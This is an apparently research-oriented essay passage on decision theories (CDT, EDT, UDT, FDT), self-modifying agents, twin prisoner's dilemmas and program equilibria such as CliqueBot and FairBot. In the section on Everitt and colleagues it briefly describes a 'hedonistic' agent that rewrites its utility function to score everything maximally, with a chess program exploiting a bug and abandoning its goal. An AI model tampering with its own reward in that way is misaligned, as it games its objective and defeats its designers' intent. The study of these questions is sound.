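EDT's faults can be fixed in a way that CDT's can't, if the agent can bind itself early enough. Meacham notes that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes can bind itself before it looks and leave with the million, whereas binding doesn't help a CDT agent if the prediction was made before the agent existed. The same contrast appears in Retro Blackmail. An EDT agent offered the patch before the researcher decides would take it, because taking it is evidence that the researcher's model of the original code takes it too. The agent then expects to lose nothing, whereas declining would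 have meant losing $100 million.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommends that an agent act as it would have bound itself to act. An agent that already does this doesn't need a chance to bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing in principle by choosing by policy in this way, because one available policy is to respond to every observation exactly as an ordinary agent would.

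MacDermott and colleagues show that this involves two changes. The agent must evaluate policies instead of single acts, and it must leave its present observation out of the evaluation. They call theories that make both changes "updateless." Without the second change, an agent that ranked policies after seeing the million in its transparent box would still choose one that took both boxes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an ordinary CDT or EDT agent wins an average of about $11,000. An agent committed in advance to leaving the thousand averages $990,010, and so does an updateless agent that has made no commitment.

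Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai describes a decision algorithm S that has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It treats the world as a program that may call S in several places, and it has preferences about how that program runs. For each possible Y, S estimates how the program would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Its choice also affects any other program that is logically equivalent to S, so a UDT agent cooperates with an exact twin.

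S never discards the possible worlds that its observations rule out. Dai illustrates this with Counterfactual Mugging, in which a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, or $5,050 on average, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays, even when it can see that the coin landed heads and it will get nothing in return. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay.

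*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes two versions of the theory, UDT1 and an improvement called UDT1.1. A UDT1 agent chooses an output for the input it has received, while a UDT1.1 agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The difference matters when copies receive different inputs and must coordinate, for instance when they win a prize only if one answers "A" and the other "B".

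A causal reasoner that chooses by policy can still defect against a twin that already exists. In the ordinary twin dilemma, the players observe nothing before they move, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. MacDermott and colleagues add that if causation is understood physically, changing the agent's policy doesn't change the twin's, so an updateless CDT agent defects. The same agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because they model the prediction there as an effect of the agent's policy. Updateless EDT and FDT agents both cooperate with the twin.

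So in the coin example, an updateless EDT agent reciprocates and gets 2 even if nobody offers to bind it. But an updateless CDT agent that started out as one of the twins does not reciprocate, for the same reason that an ordinary CDT agent declined the offer.

### Claims that UDT and FDT are stable

A UDT agent has no reason to replace its procedure, so long as other agents respond only to what it does or would do, and not to the theory it uses. Suppose the agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior, meaning its beliefs before it learned its present observations. A policy can include rewriting the procedure later, and the agent judges that act by the same prior. If the rewrite led to better results by that standard, the agent would already be following a policy that produced them.

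This makes stability almost true by definition, and some participants in the early discussions of UDT complained that this property was nearly vacuous. The argument applies equally to an updateless CDT agent that always judges policies from one fixed starting date, so we can't use stability to decide which account of "what would happen if" an agent should use.

Self-modification doesn't settle which prior to use either. In Counterfactual Mugging, suppose the agent's prior gives tails a probability of q. Paying is the better policy if 10,000q is greater than 100(1 − q), or when q is above about 1%. An agent whose prior puts tails at 0.5% refuses to pay, one that puts it at 50% pays, and neither wants to change.

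Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded about FDT, claiming only that "so far as we know" it is reflectively stable in fair problems. By a fair problem they mean, roughly, one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A predictor that punishes people for taking two boxes is fair, but one that scans their brains and punishes them for believing in CDT is not. They report that they couldn't construct a fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

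This evidence comes from working through examples. Turning it into a theorem would require a precise definition of fairness, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they lack. One of their examples shows why fairness is hard to define. In it, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The penalty depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent can never escape it, while other agents can.

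In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires an agent's choices at different times to be consistent, arguing that the agent at one time and the agent at another are not a unified decision-maker. If that is right, an EDT agent's wish to bind its later self doesn't count against EDT. But the agent would still bind itself if it could, so the view doesn't change the prediction about what self-modifying agents become.

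### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Theorems about when an agent would choose to rewrite itself leave out the link between an agent's choice and its twin's. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action and the policy that will make its next choice. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The environment then returns a percept (whatever the agent observes). The agent's total utility is a sum over all future steps, with later steps counting for less.

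They compare three ways of evaluating the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so its best move is to install one that gives every event the maximum score. In their example, a program rewarded for winning at chess finds a bug that lets it do this, then stops trying to win at chess. An "ignorant" agent keeps its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will choose all its future actions. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself, and may damage itself by accident.

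A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts that any new policy will choose its later acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are just as good by its original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. The agent gives every percept some probability, so adopting a policy that would act worse after some percept would lower its expected utility, and an agent that is still acting optimally would not do so.

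The theorem permits harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the agent's code run faster. It also applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a later policy might act badly in situations that never arise.

The most important restriction for the twin dilemma is what Everitt and colleagues call modification independence, the assumption that what the agent observes can depend on its acts in the world but not on its rewrites. They consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are suitably protected. But it rules out the situation at t=1, where the agent's rewrite changes the copy's program and therefore the move the agent later faces. It also rules out any predictor or opponent that reads the rewritten code.

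The CDT agent at t=1 is an example of what can happen without the assumption. It keeps its present preferences and correctly predicts how its successor will behave, yet has good reason to install a policy that it would not follow if nobody were going to copy it. It could even gain by changing its goals. If it made itself care about the sum of both payoffs, the copy would inherit that concern, both would cooperate, and the original would get 2 instead of 1. The theorem is best read as a result about agents whose code nobody copies or reads. It supports the claim that such agents keep their goals and standard of choice, but not that agents with different standards converge.

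### How far the starting point matters

The entries below show what an agent starting from each of the three theories does after it has had one free chance to rewrite itself. They follow from the definitions and the cases above, assuming the agent can't tell itself from its copy.

| Problem | Started with CDT | Started with EDT | Started with UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the agent after the rewrite | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
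| The twin existed before the rewrite | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Retro Blackmail, with the code stolen before the rewrite | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail, with the message sent after the rewrite | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail, with the message received before the rewrite | refuses | pays | refuses |

Agents that start from CDT and EDT behave alike in problems that begin after they rewrite themselves, and differ only in problems already under way. A CDT agent's successor ignores links to its twin or to a predictor that were in place before the rewrite. An EDT agent's successor takes those links into account but treats whatever the agent had already observed as settled, so an agent that has already received the blackmailer's message rewrites itself, if at all, into one that pays. The earlier the two agents can rewrite themselves, the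 more alike they become, though they need not become identical.

A drawback of rewriting early is that the agent depends more heavily on its prior. This is especially awkward for facts that an agent learns by calculation, such as a distant digit of π, because to choose a policy without taking them into account, it must choose before it has calculated much. Researchers working on UDT have suggested letting a version of the agent with little computing power choose the program that it will run once it has more. That version is in effect writing its own successor, so the result again depends on its decision theory, and also on how long it thinks. If it thinks too briefly, its probabilities may be poor and its policy terrible, but thinking longer may teach it things it would have done better to ignore and let rival agents commit themselves first.

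Even agents that all end up with UDT might not cooperate with one another. In the discussion below the original post, Dai imagined two people who each design an AI system, knowing that the two systems will play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with their source code hidden from each other. Dai thought that the designers could reasonably defect if they played the game in person, and that each should therefore want their system to defect too. The system would then need either an exception in its otherwise updateless program or a general rule of doing what its creator would have wanted. Dai proposed the general rule but was unsure how it related to UDT.

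## What must link the twins for one choice to settle both?

Under FDT, an agent may treat its choice as settling its twin's only if the same function produces both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

The two calculators in their comparison, one in Paris and the other in Tokyo, need not share a design or a history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately. The link can also be imperfect. Someone who sees one calculator give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the other gives the same answer, though a cosmic ray might have struck its circuits. But if both calculators are pink, that is only a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one. Ordinary causal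 dependence is a special case of the link. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

### Where each theory makes its change

All three theories tell an agent to maximise its expected payoff. They differ over the scenario it should imagine when it asks what an act is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares express this with graphs, and a small one is enough for twins. Let F stand for the output of the decision function on the present problem, A for the agent's act, B for the twin's act and V for the agent's payoff. Arrows run from F to A and from F to B, because both machines compute F, and from A and B to V. Before deciding, the agent gives a probability of p to F being "cooperate". It then picks the act a that maximises one of these quantities:

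- EDT: E[V | A = a]
- CDT: E[V | do(A = a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(F = a)]

E means expected value and the vertical bar means "given". The do operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates the variables it affects, and leaves everything else unchanged.

An EDT agent that supposes A is "cooperate" infers that F is "cooperate", and therefore that B is too. With the standard payoffs, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A CDT agent sets A directly, which cuts the arrow from F to A and leaves the probabilities of F and B unchanged. If p is the probability that B is "cooperate", the CDT agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. An FDT agent sets F, and because both acts depend on F, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

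EDT and FDT agents get the same numbers by different reasoning. The EDT agent reasons backwards from its act to whatever explains the act, then forwards to everything else with the same explanation. In the smoking case, it reasons back to the lesion. The FDT agent only reasons forwards from F, and the lesion doesn't depend on F.

MacDermott and colleagues use two graphs to show how causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) disagree. In the CDT graph, the twins' shared source code is a common cause of both their policies, while in the FDT graph, an arrow runs from the agent's own policy to its twin's.

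FDT involves some self-reference, because the agent's model must contain a variable for the output of the calculation it is using that model to perform. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless. The agent needs a name for the output but not its value, and a theorem of Kleene's shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

An FDT agent can also compare its options in the same way when it is almost sure what it will do. Suppose it is nearly certain that both twins will cooperate. When it imagines defecting, it still imagines F being "defect", and in that scenario its twin defects too, so it doesn't expect to collect 3 by defecting.

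Yudkowsky and Soares use the same framework against the dominance argument. They say that every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, so the causal version can't serve as a neutral test. They compare varying the agent's act while holding the function's output fixed to imagining that a sound calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays at 7336. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal theorists hold the output fixed. He says that when they ask what would happen if an agent took one box, they imagine its decision function recommending one box. With exact twins, though, this is still odd, because the agent must imagine that its function outputs "cooperate" while its twin's copy of the function, given the same input, outputs "defect". A causal theorist can accept this as a consequence of isolating what the act itself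 brings about, but it could not happen if both machines were working.

### How good does the match have to be?

Real copies may not match perfectly. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. If the twin makes the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is, then the conditional expected values are:

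- cooperating: qR + (1 − q)S
- defecting: qP + (1 − q)T

Cooperating has the higher value when q exceeds (T − S)/(R − P + T − S). This gives the thresholds already mentioned, 0.75 for the standard payoffs and 0.5005 for Lewis's sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, which Yudkowsky and Soares also use in their version.

The thresholds differ because they depend on how much an agent gives up by cooperating, relative to what it gains if its twin cooperates. In the standard game, the agent gives up 1 and its twin's cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating must raise the probability that the twin cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. In the dollar version, the agent gives up $1,000 and its twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, so the probability needs to rise by only a little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

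The match may also be more reliable for one choice than for the other. In both of these games, EDT's recommendation depends on the average of the two probabilities, as Lewis noted. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives a strange-looking example from Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is right about 20% of those who take one box and 90% of those who take two. The average is 55%, so EDT recommends taking one box, which doubles the chance of the million from 10% to 20% but leaves an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether people who profess EDT would really leave the $1,000 behind.

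A CDT agent rejects the calculation because q is the probability of a match given the agent's own act, and the agent uses only the unconditional probability that its twin cooperates. If it is 99% sure that the twin will defect, it values cooperating at 0.02 and defecting at 1.02. Critics object that the agent doesn't believe the first figure, since it would expect 2 on learning that it had cooperated. A causal theorist can answer that 0.02 measures what cooperating would bring about, given what the twin is probably already like, and isn't a forecast of what the agent would receive.

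An FDT agent considers both the correlation between the players' choices and its source. Suppose the other player runs the agent's own function with probability s and otherwise decides independently. With the standard payoffs, switching F from "defect" to "cooperate" gains 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates when s is above a half. (If the independent decision is a fair coin toss, this threshold corresponds to q = 0.75.) Now suppose two players match 90% of the time only because something in their town's water makes people either trusting or suspicious. An EDT agent with no other evidence about its own mood cooperates. For an FDT agent, s may be close to zero, and if so it defects.

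Most real cases fall between shared code and shared water. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who face the dollar version of the dilemma and know little about how the other decides. Alice's choice gives her some evidence about what share of such people cooperate, and so about Sue. As a rough illustration, suppose Alice starts by treating every possible share as equally likely. The probability she should assign to Sue cooperating is then two thirds if Alice cooperates and one third if she defects. Two thirds is far above the 0.5005 threshold for Neal's sums of money but below the 0.75 threshold for the standard payoffs, so under EDT she should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

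Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's only because Alice is partly ignorant of how embezzlers choose. If she already knew that each embezzler cooperates independently with some known probability, she would learn nothing about Sue's choice from her own, whatever they had in common. Neal thinks that both women should defect. Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts that of any other embezzler of the same type, so it isn't an individual prediction like the one in Newcomb's problem. His objection seems fair for the dollar version, in which even a vague resemblance is enough reason to cooperate. It applies less to exact copies, because the twin's choice does predict this particular agent's.

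### Copies that cannot differ

The case for cooperating is strongest when the players are deterministic programs. Suppose an AI system wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it and puts the two far apart in identical simulated rooms. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

Whatever one twin writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Neither could make the boards differ, even for ten million dollars. Each seems to have as much control over the distant board as over its own, in every sense except the causal one. The same goes for the two buttons, so an agent's only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. The argument doesn't depend on the agent honouring an earlier commitment, and it works just as well after the copying as before. It still holds if the twins differ slightly, such as one wearing a blue hat and the other a red one,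 as long as their choices match often enough to pass the threshold.

Some defenders of CDT have hoped to get a similar result by causal means, using the agent's uncertainty about which copy it is. This can work in Newcomb's problem. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that the participant could not then tell whether it was the real one or the simulation. If it is the real one, taking one box loses $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. If each possibility has a 50% chance, taking one box gains $499,500 on average, so even a CDT agent takes one box.

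The calculation relies on the simulation and the real participant both caring about the same person's money. A simulation that cared only about itself, and expected to be switched off in a moment, would have no reason to help the real participant. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma also care only about themselves. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is the left twin or the right one. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 in either case, so it defects.

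If both twins instead wanted only the left twin to do well, a CDT agent that didn't know which twin it was would cooperate. Cooperating would lose 1 if it were the left twin and give the left twin 2 if it were the right, for an average gain of 0.5. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma each agent wants only its own payoff, and some twins know which one they are. The two in coloured hats still match each other, and under CDT both should still defect.

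### What a rewrite does to the link

Deterministic twins with the same inputs can't rewrite themselves differently, just as they can't write different words on their whiteboards. They can diverge if their inputs differ, if they use randomness, or if someone alters only one of them.

Outside interference is the simplest way to break the link between the twins. Suppose there is a probability c that an engineer has secretly replaced the twin's program with one that always defects. The agent expects 2(1 − c) from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate only if c is below a half.

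An EDT agent may accept an offer to become a defector if its twin probably did not receive one. Suppose that each twin independently has a 10% chance of secretly receiving such an offer, and that both will otherwise cooperate. An agent that receives the offer treats its answer as evidence about its twin's answer only in the case where the twin received an offer too. If it accepts, it expects a payoff of 1 in the 10% of cases where the twin also accepted and 3 in the rest, for an average of 2.8. If it declines, it expects 2. It therefore accepts, as it would whenever the chance of an offer is below 50%. But before anyone knows who will get an offer, twins that always accept can expect an average of only 1.9, while twins that always decline can expect 2. An agent that chose its policy from its prior, as under UDT, would therefore decline.

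Rewriting can also break the link when the new program is more cooperative. Suppose one twin turns itself into a program that always cooperates, and the other, which still runs FDT, knows this. The first twin no longer computes F, so in the second twin's graph, F no longer affects the opponent's act. The second twin, following FDT, therefore defects and gets 3. So an agent that wants lasting cooperation with its copy has reason not to become a program that always cooperates, unless it is confident that the copy will do the same.

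Twins that run the same program can still make different moves if each tosses a private coin. With the standard payoffs they have no use for coins, since certain cooperation is best. But if a lone defector received 5 instead of 3, twins that used their coins to cooperate with a probability of 75% would average 2.125 each, more than the 2 they would get from always cooperating.

Neal uses a related result to argue against treating copies as a single chooser. In his example, a predictor simulates a participant three times and predicts whatever most of the simulations choose. The participant does best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal concludes that real and simulated participants are not one person who necessarily makes one choice. Their acts can indeed differ, but Neal's calculation assumes that each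 participant expects the others to randomise with the same probability as itself, so their choices of probability remain linked.

### Knowing the code without knowing what it will do

An agent may know that its twin runs the same code without knowing what that code will output. In MacDermott and colleagues' definition of the twin dilemma, the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code and knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both, but it can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

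The evidential argument depends on the agent knowing that the programs are the same but not knowing their output. If it didn't know that they were the same, its choice would give it less evidence about its twin's. If it already knew the output, its choice would give it no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an EDT agent that is certain it will defect can't even evaluate cooperating, because it would have to condition on something with a probability of zero. Schwarz objects that many philosophers don't accept that such conditional values are always undefined, and that it is unclear why an undefined value should count as worse than a low one.

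A twin's choice can give it evidence about its partner even after it notices which way it is leaning. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's answer to Eells's point about self-knowledge, and the answer applies well here. If the players share the mechanism of deliberation itself, an agent that knows all its beliefs, desires and passing inclinations still doesn't know which option they will lead to. It learns that by deciding, and until then either choice would be informative about its partner.

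Identical code doesn't guarantee matching choices, either. Suppose a light comes on in one agent's room to signal that its copy has already chosen, while the light in the other room stays off. Both agents still run the same program, but on different inputs, and it might cooperate when the light is off and defect when the light is on. An agent that sees the light needs to know whether its program would respond the same way in both situations, and it can't learn this just by checking that the source code is identical.

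### What would follow if a fixed program gave another output?

FDT's main difficulty is that, for a deterministic program, one of the two scenarios it compares is mathematically impossible. If the program outputs "cooperate" on a given input, the claim that it outputs "defect" is as necessarily false as the claim that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yet the agent has to work out what would happen if it did output "defect". Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible.

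Ordinary logic does not settle what would have happened if one of two deterministic twins had cooperated, when in fact both defected. One can prove that the other would have cooperated too, since they run the same program, but also that it would still have defected, since that program outputs "defect". Supposing that the program cooperated contradicts the fact that it defects, and anything follows from a contradiction. Both answers are therefore true, and cooperating would have been worth both 2 and 0.

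Schwarz makes this objection in general form. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime will accept whatever they can derive from that, including contradictions. An FDT agent that reasoned this way in Newcomb's problem would conclude that, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. He adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, since it would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic while also being certain of a claim that arithmetic refutes. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that James Joyce's theorem about CDT could give FDT a foundation, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

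Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. But they consider the problem technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, and people already handle such questions quite well.

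The comparison with an open conjecture works best for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do. It is much weaker for an agent that can easily predict its own output, because considering a different output is then like supposing that a known theorem is false. The agent also needs to know whether its twin would choose differently if the agent did, and someone can be uncertain about a conjecture without knowing what else would change if it were false.

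Supporters of FDT have also replied that the impossibility isn't unique to FDT. A commenter under Schwarz's post quotes Soares as saying that "*all* decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, an algorithm that compares its options and outputs the best one makes any other output contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a deterministic CDT agent can only take one physical act, so it has no more real control over its act than an FDT agent has over its function. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that FDT agents are deluded about their powers, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which consequences follow from an impossible supposition.

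Schwarz asks why the supposition should be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this problem, which is possible because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a somewhat similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reply that the agent would then have to imagine everyone who predicts its actual function behaving as if that function had changed, which brings back the original problem. Something similar happens with twins. If the agent imagines being the cooperative kind, whether its twin also cooperates depends on whether the agent holds fixed that the two are alike or holds fixed what the twin is like now. The supposition is no longer impossible, but the agent still has to choose between the symmetry argument and the dominance argument.

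### When do two programs compute the same function?

Suppose FDT gives different outputs for two problems. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines changing the first output may hold the second fixed. The answer matters for twins that receive slightly different inputs. If the agent may hold the second output fixed, two copies, one in a red room and one in a green room, could each treat the other's choice as a separate matter and defect. If it may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of acting in a certain way in some quite different problem.

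In practice, Yudkowsky and Soares link inputs that seem relevantly alike. They describe an agent that wants to get fit but hates each visit to the gym. A CDT agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going next week. An FDT agent sees no relevant difference between this week's decision and next week's, assumes it will make the same choice each time, and goes. This leaves "relevant" undefined, though the assumption seems sensible for gym visits. An agent that sees a benefit in defecting against its twin has an incentive to treat some difference between them as relevant.

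The same vagueness affects programs. Requiring identical code is too strict, since it would rule out programs that differ only in a variable's name, as well as the two calculators, which differed in design. But it is too loose to require only identical outputs. An FDT agent and a program that always cooperates make the same move in the twin dilemma, but the FDT agent has no reason to think that the other program's move depends on its own reasoning. The right standard presumably involves programs reaching the same answer for the same reasons, but there is no accepted definition of that. No general method can determine even whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output.

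Schwarz also worries that the link extends too far. In his example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. The commenter replied that a perfect link would require an endless line of ancestors who all faced the same choice, so the case could not arise. Schwarz answered that he meant the link to be only probable, which removes the contradiction. He saw no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better in such a case.

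### How could an agent find out what depends on its choice?

Even with a clear definition, an FDT agent would need a way to discover which things depend on its function. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and compare FDT with EDT and CDT. An EDT agent can watch similar agents face the same decision and record what they did and how they fared. A CDT agent can in principle learn from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents, provided that no predictor foresees the assignments. For FDT, the experimenter would have to change how a piece of source code behaves everywhere it runs, and nobody has explained how to learn the results of such a change from observation. Yudkowsky and Soares call a closely related question perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

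For twins, this gives EDT a practical advantage. An observer who watched many pairs of copies play could estimate q by counting how often they matched, but couldn't tell from the count how many matches came from shared computation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to them to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and it needs no theory of counterpossibles. If they are right, the unsolved problem matters more for explaining why twins should cooperate than for deciding whether they should.

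In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) models an agent's decision theory and beliefs as separate variables. A policy-maker then asks how much people would earn on average if everyone adopted a given theory, perhaps through education, which is an ordinary causal question. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how much a change of theory would change the predictions. People earn more with CDT if moving everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by less than the small prize divided by the large one, or 0.001 for the usual sums. If the increase is greater, they earn more with EDT. This assumes that people's beliefs are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

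Sjölander doesn't model agents that interact, but the standard payoffs fit the same formula, with 1 as the small prize and the twin's cooperation, worth 2, as the large one. A cooperative theory then earns more than an uncooperative one if installing it raises the probability that the twin cooperates by more than 0.5. A policy-maker who changes everyone's theory raises that probability from 0 to 1, because both twins change. An engineer who changes only one existing twin doesn't raise it at all. Neither calculation involves supposing that a program gives an output it doesn't give, because the variable is which theory an agent follows, not what the theory recommends. For the same reason, someone choosing a program for the twins can use the model, but a twin that already has its program and is working out what to do can't.

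## What changes when each agent can read the other's source code?

In the four-step schedule, a CDT agent at t=3 refused to become a cooperator because no change to its own program could affect its twin. If each twin receives the full text of the other's program between t=3 and t=4, its move can depend on that text. The agent's rewrite at t=3 can then cause its twin to cooperate or defect.

To benefit from this, the agent needs a program whose move depends on what it reads. The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the standard payoffs, the agent would score as follows with each of three programs it might install.

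| | Twin always defects | Twin always cooperates | Twin runs CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent always cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent runs CliqueBot | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A CDT agent treats its twin's choice of program as fixed, so it compares the payoffs within each column. CliqueBot earns as much as constant defection against a twin that always cooperates or always defects, and 1 more against a twin that runs CliqueBot. The agent therefore installs CliqueBot if it thinks there is any chance its twin will too. The dominance argument, which ruled out cooperation when the code was hidden, now favours a program that can cooperate.

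A longer list of programs would complicate this. The twin might run a perverse program that cooperates only with programs that always defect. CliqueBot would then earn 1, while always defecting would earn 3. A CDT agent would therefore install CliqueBot only if it thought its twin was more than twice as likely to run CliqueBot as the perverse program.

Timing still matters, because a twin that has read only the agent's old program will respond to that program, as the blackmailer did in Retro Blackmail. The program that the twin reads must also be the one that makes the move. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that such an agent benefits from the other agent having read its code, but makes its cooperative move only afterwards. If it were still using CDT by then, it would defect. Critch concludes that CDT is not an adequate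 framework for agents that read each other's code. This seems right for choosing a move but too strong for choosing a program, where CDT leads to sensible choices.

### Program games and CliqueBot

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this setting its standard form. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs a move in an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The players receive the payoffs for those moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public, and each would prefer that only the other did so.

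The programs must always stop and produce a move, and CliqueBot must be able to refer to its own text. The second requirement is easy to meet, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing itself.

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched can then get at most 1, which is worse than the 2 from cooperating.

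R. Preston McAfee described a program of this kind in 1984, and J. V. Howard described another in 1988. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the idea and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a player can secure 1 by defecting. Suppose that both players submit the same program, which defects if the two texts differ. If the texts match, it always cooperates as player 2 and cooperates with a probability of 75% as player 1. Player 1 then expects 2.25 and player 2 expects 1.5, and either would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. So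 visible code allows mutual cooperation, but it also allows unequal arrangements between copies that can tell which of them is player 1.

CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches its own. Critch notes that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's version, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, written as a mathematical formula, would have defected against each other. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but would then have to anticipate every partner.

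This can matter even for exact twins. They will write the same text as each other if they rewrite themselves, but a CDT agent at t=3 doesn't treat its own choice of text as evidence about its twin's. It has to guess which of many equally good versions its twin will install, and may have little reason to favour any of them.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour. Its program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If these axioms are sound, meaning they prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that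 cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof about one would seem to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen in a version of this game, and around 95% predicted defection.

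The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "there is a proof of P", and let ⊢ P mean that the axioms prove P. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P itself. In symbols:

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

This is surprising because we would expect a trustworthy set of axioms to be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for any statement P. According to the theorem, the axioms can prove this only when they also prove P itself.

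To apply the theorem, let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, and FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A. The axioms can establish this from the code, so ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B.
2. Combining these gives ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
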